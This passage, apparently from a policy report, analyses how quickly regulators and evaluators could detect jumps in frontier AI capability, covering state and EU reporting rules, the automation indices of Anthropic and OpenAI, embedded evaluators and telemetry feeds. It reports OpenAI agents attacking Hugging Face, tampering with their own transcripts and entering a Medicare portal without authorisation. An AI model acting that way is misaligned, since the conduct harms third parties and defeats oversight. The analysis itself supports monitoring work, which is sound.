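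This is still a forecast, and there is little evidence for it so far. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to limit cyberattacks, not to keep a research tool from competitors, and it published the results anyway. Even a leading company needs revenue to pay for computing power, which gives it a reason to sell something. Shlegeris also mentions regulation and employee demands as possible pressures towards openness. But he expects that the leading company could become much more secretive if AI began to speed up its research substantially. The short delays of 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how long the delay would be during such an acceleration, which is what monitors most want to detect.

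### When the developer itself finds out late

In the cases so far, developers knew what their systems could do before outsiders did, but sometimes developers find out late too. Shlegeris notes that the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. In 2026 there were more serious cases, in which developers discovered only afterwards what their AI agents had done. Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions two cases involving OpenAI's agents. In one, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, they gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

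| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 (report to the government) |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 (Hugging Face discloses the attack) |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | from April 2026 | by 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |

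The dates for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report and *Fortune*'s coverage. Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, so even a rule requiring OpenAI to report within an hour of that finding would not have produced an earlier warning. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

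Anthropic's breaches occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest. Staff who believe a test is confined to a simulation have no reason to report an attack on a real organisation.

Disclosure delay therefore has two parts:

disclosure delay = time until the developer notices + time until it reports

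A reporting deadline can shorten only the time between noticing a problem and reporting it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about two months to notice and about one more to tell the government. A rule requiring immediate reporting would have cut roughly one month of the three. To cut the other two, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely.

A jump in capability can go unnoticed in the same way. If a developer runs its full set of tests on a model in training once a month, a sudden improvement will go unmeasured for two weeks on average and for up to a month (own arithmetic). Detection will take longer if the tests are too easy or the testers fail to bring out the new skill. The developer cannot report the jump to a monitor before detecting it.

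## What reporting rules reveal, and how soon

When a developer notices a jump in capability, the rules that apply to it determine whether and how quickly it must report the jump. Most of these rules tie reports to a release, an incident, a calendar date or an amount of computing power. Only the EU's code of practice makes a change in capability a reason for a new report, and the developer judges whether the change is large enough.

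| Report | Trigger | Content | Due | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (California, New York, Illinois) | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | By the day of release | The public |
| Internal-use summary (California) | Calendar | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | State emergency office |
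| Internal-use summary (New York) | Calendar | The same | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | State financial regulator |
| Incident report (California) | Critical safety incident | Account of the incident | 15 days after discovery | State emergency office |
| Incident report (New York, Illinois) | Critical safety incident | Account of the incident | 72 hours | State agencies |
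| Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Calendar | Compliance and internal controls | Yearly | The public, through published results |
| Notification (EU) | Computing power used in training | That the model meets the threshold | Two weeks | European Commission |
| Model Report (EU) | Placing on the market, or a material change | Evaluation results and capabilities | When the model goes on the market | EU AI Office |
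| Early access (US executive order, voluntary) | Planned release to trusted partners | The model itself | Up to 30 days before that release | Federal agencies |

### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, became the model for the other two state laws. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties that matter to a monitor apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

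The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which means giving a third party access to use it. Use by the developer's own staff and access for outside testers do not count. The report must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. A developer could double its rate of progress in AI research and still comply without publishing any score that shows it.

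The internal-use summary is the only regular state report that covers a model before release. It goes to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the developer chooses "another reasonable schedule" and informs the office. The summary must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that has started using a much stronger model but has not yet assessed it has nothing new to summarise. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess these risks. This reduces the gap in reporting but leaves them considerable freedom over when to make the assessment.

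The law does not count a jump in capability as a critical safety incident. Such an incident must involve death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

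The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain the boundary is. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, so the attack might qualify as deception. If it did, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July, still after Hugging Face's own disclosure.

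Monitors outside government, such as METR and Epoch AI, see little of what developers file. The quarterly internal-use summaries and the incident reports are both exempt from California's public records law, so these monitors will learn nothing directly from the summaries. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised, aggregated information.

### What New York and Illinois add

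New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats much of California's wording. It gives the state more control over timing, because a developer that wants to report less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts running when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer can't postpone it by leaving its investigation unfinished.

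New York's office may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, including federal ones such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California's sharing clause lists incident reports and employee reports but omits the summaries. New York's office can also consider additional reporting requirements through regulation. It could probably use this power to ask for specific measurements without a new law, which would make New York one of the easier places to improve the content of reports.

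Large developers must also register in New York every two years. They list their owners, addresses and contact persons, but not their models.

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The 72-hour incident rule starts in January 2027. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also lists periodic summaries of risks from internal use. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires a yearly audit, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Skadden.

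The audit could reveal that a developer skipped or misdescribed an assessment, but possibly not until a year later, and it does not produce a new measurement of capability. It helps detection mainly because a developer that expects an audit has more reason to file accurate summaries on time. Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This would make developers easier to compare if the summaries contain comparable figures.

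### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has the earliest trigger. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A notification can therefore arrive before training ends. The Commission learns from it that a large model exists or is coming, but not whether the model's capabilities are above trend.

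The details come later, in the Model Report under the Act's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, say this report contains detailed evaluation results and descriptions of capabilities, more than any US state requires. It is due when the model goes on the market, and developers have to update it if capabilities change materially, for example because the model gains new tools or more computing power per task. Before a model goes on the market, the AI Office mainly receives the developer's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

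It is unclear whether a model used only inside a company counts as being on the market. The Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which can include service for the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models would fall within the Act this way. They also write that regulators would still not know what internal models can do, because Model Reports are required only once a model is on the market. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, it should also trigger the Model Report. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a monitor should not rely on receiving Model Reports for internal models.

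### Federal access and the White House accord

The US federal government has chosen voluntary access to models over required reports. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies until 1 August 2026 to design a framework for this access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

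Access to a model is more useful than a summary because it lets the government run its own tests. But the 30 days of access is a maximum, so a developer can offer one day or none without breaking any rule. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

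Internal use of Claude Mythos Preview began 42 days before its release to partners (own arithmetic). A full 30-day window would have opened 12 days after internal use began, and a 14-day window after 28 days. A 90-day window would have covered the whole period. For a model kept internal for six months, as GPT-4 was, the government would wait about five months even with a full 30-day window.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An external auditor could learn of a jump early, but this would help a monitor only if the auditor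 were free to share the information.

### How old the information is

Reports that arrive every *T* months contain news up to *T* months old, and *T*/2 months old on average if developments are spread evenly over the period. The table applies this to the main rules (own arithmetic), assuming that developers file on the last permitted day and include everything they know by then. The rows for reports at release use the time that Mythos Preview and GPT-4 were held internally.

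| Report | Oldest information | Average age | Covers a model used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary, every three months | 3 months | 1.5 months | Yes, once the developer has assessed it |
| Incident report, California | 15 days | 15 days | Yes |
| Incident report, New York and Illinois | 3 days | 3 days | Yes |
| Yearly audit, Illinois | 12 months, plus the audit itself | 6 months, plus the audit itself | Controls only |
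| EU notification | 14 days | 14 days | Unclear |
| Report at release, after 42 days of internal use | 42 days | 21 days | No in the US states, unclear in the EU |
| Report at release, after six months of internal use | 6 months | 3 months | No in the US states, unclear in the EU |
| Federal access 30 days before release, after 42 days of internal use | 12 days | 6 days | No |

The ages count from when the developer learns something. If it tests its internal models only every two months, a quarterly summary can describe a situation up to five months old. If a developer in California chose a half-yearly schedule, and that schedule counted as reasonable, both age figures for the summary would double.

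The quickest reports cover incidents, which reveal little about the trend. A quarterly summary could reveal more, but at recent disclosure delays it would often arrive too late to help. If filing dates fall every 91 days, a 42-day delay before publication includes one only 46% of the time. Otherwise, the developer would publish its results before it had to file. Averaged over all possible start dates, California would have learned about a model like Mythos Preview from a quarterly summary only ten days before the public did. For a model kept internal for six months, the average gain would be four and a half months (own arithmetic). Quarterly reporting therefore provides little extra warning unless companies start keeping models internal for longer.

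### Models that never leave the company

Kwon and Casper examined the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. They found three kinds of gap in how these frameworks treat internal use: the scope is unclear, assessments happen at fixed points in time, and regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist.

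The Senate bill shows the problem of scope most clearly. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, which is far more than any rule now in force requires. But its main penalty is a ban on deployment without compliance, and it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for years without facing that penalty. The department could ask for the model's weights only if it already knew which company to ask.

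Under the state laws, a developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper's main objection is that neither law defines that word. The objection is fair, but it matters less for the quarterly summaries, because the clause requiring them does not use the word. In that clause, the reference to "any assessment" is probably the larger gap.

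Timing is a problem because internal models change without a release date. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February, with new training and new tools. Each change may look too small to report under the company's own criteria, but together they produce a much more capable system by March. Quarterly reports catch some of this, but only in summary and only what the company has measured, so both the developer and the state can miss accumulated small changes.

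The revenue threshold spares smaller firms a burden, but it leaves another gap in reporting by exempting the kind of company outsiders know least about. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has never released a model and is unlikely to have $500 million in yearly revenue. Unless affiliated companies bring it over the threshold, it does not have to send California or New York internal-use summaries, and it would have to report only critical safety incidents until it releases a model.

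Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it does work the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would target the right systems but depend on the company's own description of them. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model internally would be easier to verify, though it tracks risk less closely. The computing limit seems the better starting point for detecting jumps because a regulator could apply it without first agreeing with the developer on what counts as research.

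### Reports without numbers

Even a timely report on an internal model may not help a monitor. The state laws support Chan and colleagues' complaint about missing indicators. They specify that an internal-use summary must cover catastrophic risk, but they do not require any particular test, score or unit. Developers also define their own risk thresholds. Two companies could file honest summaries that nobody can compare, and one company could change its method between quarters, making its own summaries useless for tracking a trend.

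Readers may learn from a summary only that a model remains below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 8 ECI points above the old trend and capability jumps by 5 points, with the usual measurement error of 2 points. The first model after the jump would still score below the threshold 93% of the time, and someone who read only the summary would become very slightly more confident that nothing had changed. The exact score would have provided 3.1 log units of evidence for the jump on average, enough by itself to set off the alarm in the earlier example (own arithmetic).

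Chan and colleagues want companies to send governments and independent auditors standardised reports on their internal AI research. They would reserve the strictest duties for companies at the frontier of AI research capabilities or above some meaningful threshold, and acknowledge that choosing the threshold involves trade-offs.

### Three proposals for undisclosed models

The America First Policy Institute focuses on a gap in the executive order, which provides for access only to models that a developer plans to release. The order also lets developers ask whether a model "under development" qualifies, but it is unclear whether this involves testing and, if so, at what stage.

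The institute proposes three ways to close the gap. The mildest is to interpret the existing voluntary framework as covering undisclosed models. A stronger option would require top companies to give agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury access to these models. In both cases, agencies would get access as soon as a model's results on the classified tests matched or exceeded those of the best other model available inside the company. The third option is a periodic report, for example monthly, on a company's strongest undisclosed models. The report could be required or voluntary, and could include the models' benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to running them.

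A trigger based on capability is harder to avoid than one based on a model's name. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order placed export controls on two models by name, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute cites reports that a successor finished training later that month and did not face the controls.

But the proposed trigger, if read literally, could require a new submission every few days during training, because each new snapshot may beat the previous one. Requiring a minimum improvement would solve this, but smaller gains could then accumulate unseen. The classified tests also cover only cyber capabilities for now. The institute wants to add others, such as biological weapons, once they become dangerous enough, but a jump in AI research ability could go unreported in the meantime.

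The monthly report would suit trend monitoring best, because it could supply dated scores even when nothing dramatic had happened. Its information would be two weeks old on average and at most a month old. If a model were kept internal for 42 days, a monthly report would reach the government an average of 27 days before publication, compared with ten days for a quarterly report (own arithmetic). The report would go only to government offices, so independent monitors would not benefit unless those offices published something.

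### Are wider duties worth it?

Opponents of wider duties point first to cost. The executive order rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and Kwon and Casper accept that a broad definition of internal use could burden ordinary research and discourage useful experiments. Closer oversight costs more and requires regulators who can interpret what they see, and audits require qualified auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that an earlier version of SB 53 postponed its audit requirement until 2030 so that the industry could grow. The enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

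Cost is a much stronger objection to audits than to reporting scores. Leading developers already test their models during training and keep the results, so sending a fixed set of results each month would take little extra work. The state laws reduce duplication by accepting a system card as a transparency report. Illinois kept its audits despite the objections, but lawmakers moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified what an audit should include, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report.

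A more serious objection is that the reports could leak. Test results can reveal which research methods work, and every additional office that holds them is another target for theft. The America First Policy Institute warns that foreign adversaries are trying to steal undisclosed models, yet its monthly report could also list weaknesses in a company's models and infrastructure. A collection of such reports from every leading developer would be extremely valuable to those adversaries.

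Kwon and Casper reply that regulators in banking, nuclear power and medicine have found ways to verify confidential information without publishing it. The state laws restrict who may read internal-use summaries, and the Illinois amendments added protocols for proprietary information. These precedents show that confidential reporting can work, but they don't show that a small state office can defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. Limiting the regular report to dates and scores would reduce the damage from a leak, and a company could report its vulnerabilities through a separate, more secure channel.

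The present summaries are too coarse to justify the effort, as critics can also argue, but that is a reason to ask for numbers rather than less reporting. Numbers create a different risk, because Kwon and Casper warn that companies may train models to pass any test that triggers a legal duty. Companies would have less reason to do this if no particular score in the report had legal consequences.

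Leading developers currently publish most results within weeks, so a mandatory report is nearly redundant for recent models, as the ten-day gain from quarterly filing shows. But a company is most likely to stop publishing voluntarily when it has a large lead or when its own models are speeding up its research. A legislature that waited until then would have to write the rule, set up an office and settle the format of reports while progress was already accelerating. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it in December 2025.

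## What inside access and continuous data would add

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much of their research AI systems now do, although no law required it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot reveal the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The published figures provide some evidence about that loop, but they do not measure how capable the systems are or how fast they are improving.

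### Anthropic's automation index

By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D) in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. (The September paper by Chan and colleagues dates the 1% to March.) Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without a human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

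IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and what AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level. Both the records and the rater therefore come from Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and says there are no standard methods yet.

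Anthropic apparently reconstructed most of the series. Its chart starts in August 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), but the task list comes from July 2026, so the company probably rated the earlier months afterwards. This could distort the slope, because a list drawn up in July omits tasks that staff had stopped doing by then, and older records may contain less detail about how people used AI. Rating the months afterwards also means that nobody could have used the index as a warning in the spring. Future values should be more useful for detection, because Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). The August value came out 17 days after the month ended.

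### OpenAI's agent-workdays

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, added up across all the researchers' AI agents. The ratio corresponds to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher (own arithmetic). Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human working time.

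This measure needs no ratings, so OpenAI could update it daily. But an agent that spends six hours on a failed approach counts as much as one that solves a problem in six hours. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall even though AI was doing just as much.

OpenAI also had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty. However, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These results are closer to a measure of capability, but they cover only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Success rates will also understate improvement if researchers delegate harder tasks as agents get better.

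### Why neither figure measures the pace of progress

The share of work above a threshold can rise sharply even when the underlying change is steady. Suppose tasks differ in how easily AI can take them over, these differences follow a bell curve, and better models move the whole curve past the AL4 threshold at constant speed. If the share rises from 1% to 26% in six months, it is 7% after three months, 58% after nine and 85% after twelve (own arithmetic). Someone who saw only the share might wrongly report an explosion followed by a slowdown.

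Automation also speeds up research less than its share of the work might suggest. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast (own arithmetic). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because experiments must wait for computing power. OpenAI likewise warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agent use.

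Anthropic's estimate of the effect is more modest than the rise in its index. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company wrote in its August risk report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but that it does not yet believe the work is going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it covers the change in pace from all causes, not only AI assistance.

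Even a reliable measure of how much AI helps researchers would not show how much it speeds up overall progress. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, who gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four, as gentic.news reports. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift as it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a true fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's figure and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's (own arithmetic).

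### Which indicators could give early warning

Measures of capability show a feedback loop late. METR (2026) calls acceleration in time horizons or the ECI "intrinsically a lagging metric", because it appears only after a model has the new capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how companies use AI in research and oversee it. These six seem the most useful for early warning.

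| Indicator | What would probably change first | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of computing power | AI agents inside the company use more, relative to customers | Customer demand falls, or agents become more efficient |
| Computing as a share of R&D spending | Spending shifts from salaries to computing | Chip prices rise, or the company starts a larger training run |
| Researchers' time | People write less code and spend more time directing and checking AI | The company changes its priorities, or people do more of their thinking away from the screen |
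| Staff surveys | Researchers report large time savings on particular tasks | Enthusiasm inflates the answers, and people stop counting tasks they no longer do |
| Permission lists | AI may start training runs or change important code without human approval | Everyday practice differs from the written rules |
| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | The amount falls faster than before | Larger training runs cause the gain, or the best achievable score stays the same |

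The distribution of computing power is probably the best of these to report regularly. Companies already track it closely for planning and cost control, and a large shift towards internal agents would be hard to miss. But it is among the most commercially sensitive, since it shows how a company's resources compare with its competitors'.

This indicator can falsely suggest a sharp slowdown if it tracks only the strongest model, as OpenAI's data from the summer show. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The total therefore fell by only about 2% (own arithmetic).

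The share of spending that goes to computing has a ceiling of 100%, like many benchmark scores. A company that spends $1 billion on research staff and $4 billion on computing has a share of 80%. Raising computing to $9 billion brings the share to 90%, and raising it to $19 billion brings the share to 95%. The ratio of computing to staff spending rises from 4 to 9 to 19, so it would show the later changes more clearly (own arithmetic, with invented amounts).

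Staff surveys are the cheapest indicator and could start immediately. Time tracking would give more objective data, because software could use AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. Employees may object to the surveillance, however. Permission lists are less informative about amounts of work, but a rule changes on a definite date, possibly before the new practice becomes common.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag because they record automation that has already happened. This lag is less of a problem for monitoring capability, since automation comes before the better models it helps to build. Chan and colleagues write in their September paper that some current training runs last three months or more. A change in how researchers work could therefore be visible months before the model that benefits from it.

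A bottleneck makes it harder to infer research speed from the share of work that is automated. If a company has automated 95% of its research and only the human part takes time, raising that share to 99% would make the research five times as fast (own arithmetic). On a chart of automated work, the increase would look like a small step near the top.

Fixed triggers are similarly hard to apply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, suggests that planners reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic was far past that mark by August if AL3 work counts as substantially automated, but only about halfway there if AL4 is required. The report's broader recommendation seems sounder. It calls for tracking several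 imperfect indicators in real time, because annual assessments would be too slow if progress accelerated soon.

An indicator of the pace itself could beat the cube-root rule for accelerations. With *r* readings a month, each with an independent error σ_v in the growth rate, the delay for a change of Δ in that rate is approximately

T = 2σ_v²b / (Δ²r)

The earlier example used a threshold *b* of 3 log units and a rise in growth of 15 points a year. A monthly indicator that measured the growth rate with an error of 7.5 points a year would detect that rise in 1.5 months, compared with 3.6 months for monthly readings of capability. With an error of about 12 points, the advantage disappears (own arithmetic). Nobody has an indicator that precise. Anthropic and Redwood also disagree about how to convert uplift into progress, and an error in that conversion would recur every month, so more readings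 would not average it out.

### Testing before release and during training

METR and AISI sometimes test a model before its release. This gives monitors a head start of days or weeks, but they still receive the model only when the developer has nearly finished it.

Testing during training would remove more of the delay. Developers periodically save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and a monitor could run the same tests on each one. But an early checkpoint's score can't be compared directly with a finished model's, because the later stages of training add many of the skills that benchmarks measure. The monitor would need scores from earlier models at the same stage, and even these may not be comparable if the developer has changed the order of its training.

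Perplexity, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, avoids part of this problem because it falls gradually from the start of training. OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Perplexity can show that a new model is learning faster than its predecessors did, but not which skills will appear or when, since some appear only once perplexity falls below a certain level.

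### Evaluators inside the companies

The most ambitious arrangement has outside evaluators work inside the company. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic first chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two firms already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

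Publication rights caused more trouble than access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

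On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, though it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Only METR has this level of access so far. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need permission to publish.

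METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic followed in November. It is the best evidence so far that inside access helps with detection, because it drew on evaluation scores for unreleased models, which most outsiders did not have.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, whose terms Mowshowitz quotes at length:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months, to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers.
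- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour for six weeks and cannot publish results on models used only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz argues that this falls well short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get no access to Slack and can talk only to certain people. The projects are also limited for trend monitoring, because none of the four, as announced, regularly measures how fast capability is growing. Their access to checkpoints and unreleased models could support such measurements, but OpenAI would have to agree to a wider scope.

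An embedded team also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will be slower to mention an unexpected result.

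### Automatic feeds

A monitor could receive telemetry, the data that a company's systems record automatically, without anyone having to write a report. Much of this data already exists. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that software checked every action before the agent carried it out. A daily feed could include how long the agents ran, how much computing power they used and the scores of every model in training.

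The feed should contain the raw counts along with any index calculated from them. If Anthropic switches to a newer Claude as the rater, for example, its index could move even if the work hasn't changed, and a monitor would need the old tasks rated again to tell whether the new rater caused the move. The feed works best alongside an embedded evaluator, because the data is easy to misunderstand without knowledge of the company. The evaluator could explain why computing power dropped in a particular week and check that the numbers match internal records.

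Sarma and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which no company wants to be the only one sharing data that might help competitors or attract regulation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry totals. Totals protect each company's data but slow detection. If one of four equally large companies doubled its growth, the industry's average growth would rise by only a quarter as much as that company's. By the cube-root rule, this smaller acceleration would take 2.5 times as long to detect with the same measurement error (own arithmetic).

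### How quickly nuclear inspectors try to detect diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its timeliness goals, which set how quickly it aims to detect a diversion, depend on how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into weapon components. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, this could take days or weeks, so the goal is one month. The goal is three months for the same materials in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

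A monitor of AI could set its goal for detection time in a similar way, by subtracting the time needed to respond from the time until a change becomes dangerous. To use invented numbers, if a doubling of growth would become dangerous after twelve months and a response took eight, the monitor would have four months to detect it. A monitor would have to estimate both times separately for each danger, since a jump in cyberattack skills leaves less time than a gradual rise in research ability.

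The comparison with the IAEA has serious limits. The IAEA can weigh plutonium and check the amount against a state's records, but AI capability has no natural unit, and a developer can copy a model without anything going missing. IAEA inspectors also have rights under international agreements, while AI evaluators rely on contracts that companies can decline to renew.

The time needed to make a weapon component also changes little from year to year, whereas a fixed detection goal for AI would become weaker as progress sped up. At ten times today's pace, a one-month goal would have to shrink to three days to keep the same amount of progress from going undetected (own arithmetic).

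### Delays by type of access (own arithmetic)

The cube-root formula from the earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much time each form of access would save. The assumptions are the same, with growth doubling from 15 to 30 ECI points a year. The two-month disclosure delay is close to the recent estimates of how far ahead insiders are. One public reading every seven weeks is 0.62 a month, slightly more than the 0.6 used earlier.

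| What the monitor receives | Disclosure delay (months) | Accumulation delay (months) | Total for a doubling of growth (months) | Delay for a 5-point jump, if one reading is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public results, every seven weeks | 2 | 4.2 | 6.2 | about two months |
| The same results, one month earlier | 1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | about one month |
| One current internal reading a month | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | about half a month |
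| One current internal reading a week | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | a few days |

Monthly readings from inside access cut the time to detect an acceleration by 2.6 months, 2.0 of which come from ending the disclosure delay. Weekly readings cut it by a further 1.4 months.

Inside access is especially valuable for detecting level jumps, because it can cut the detection delay from months to days. The first reading after a jump sets off the alarm only about half the time, and detection takes 1.7 readings on average. This raises the average delay to 3.1 months with public results, 1.2 months with monthly inside readings and eight days with weekly inside readings.

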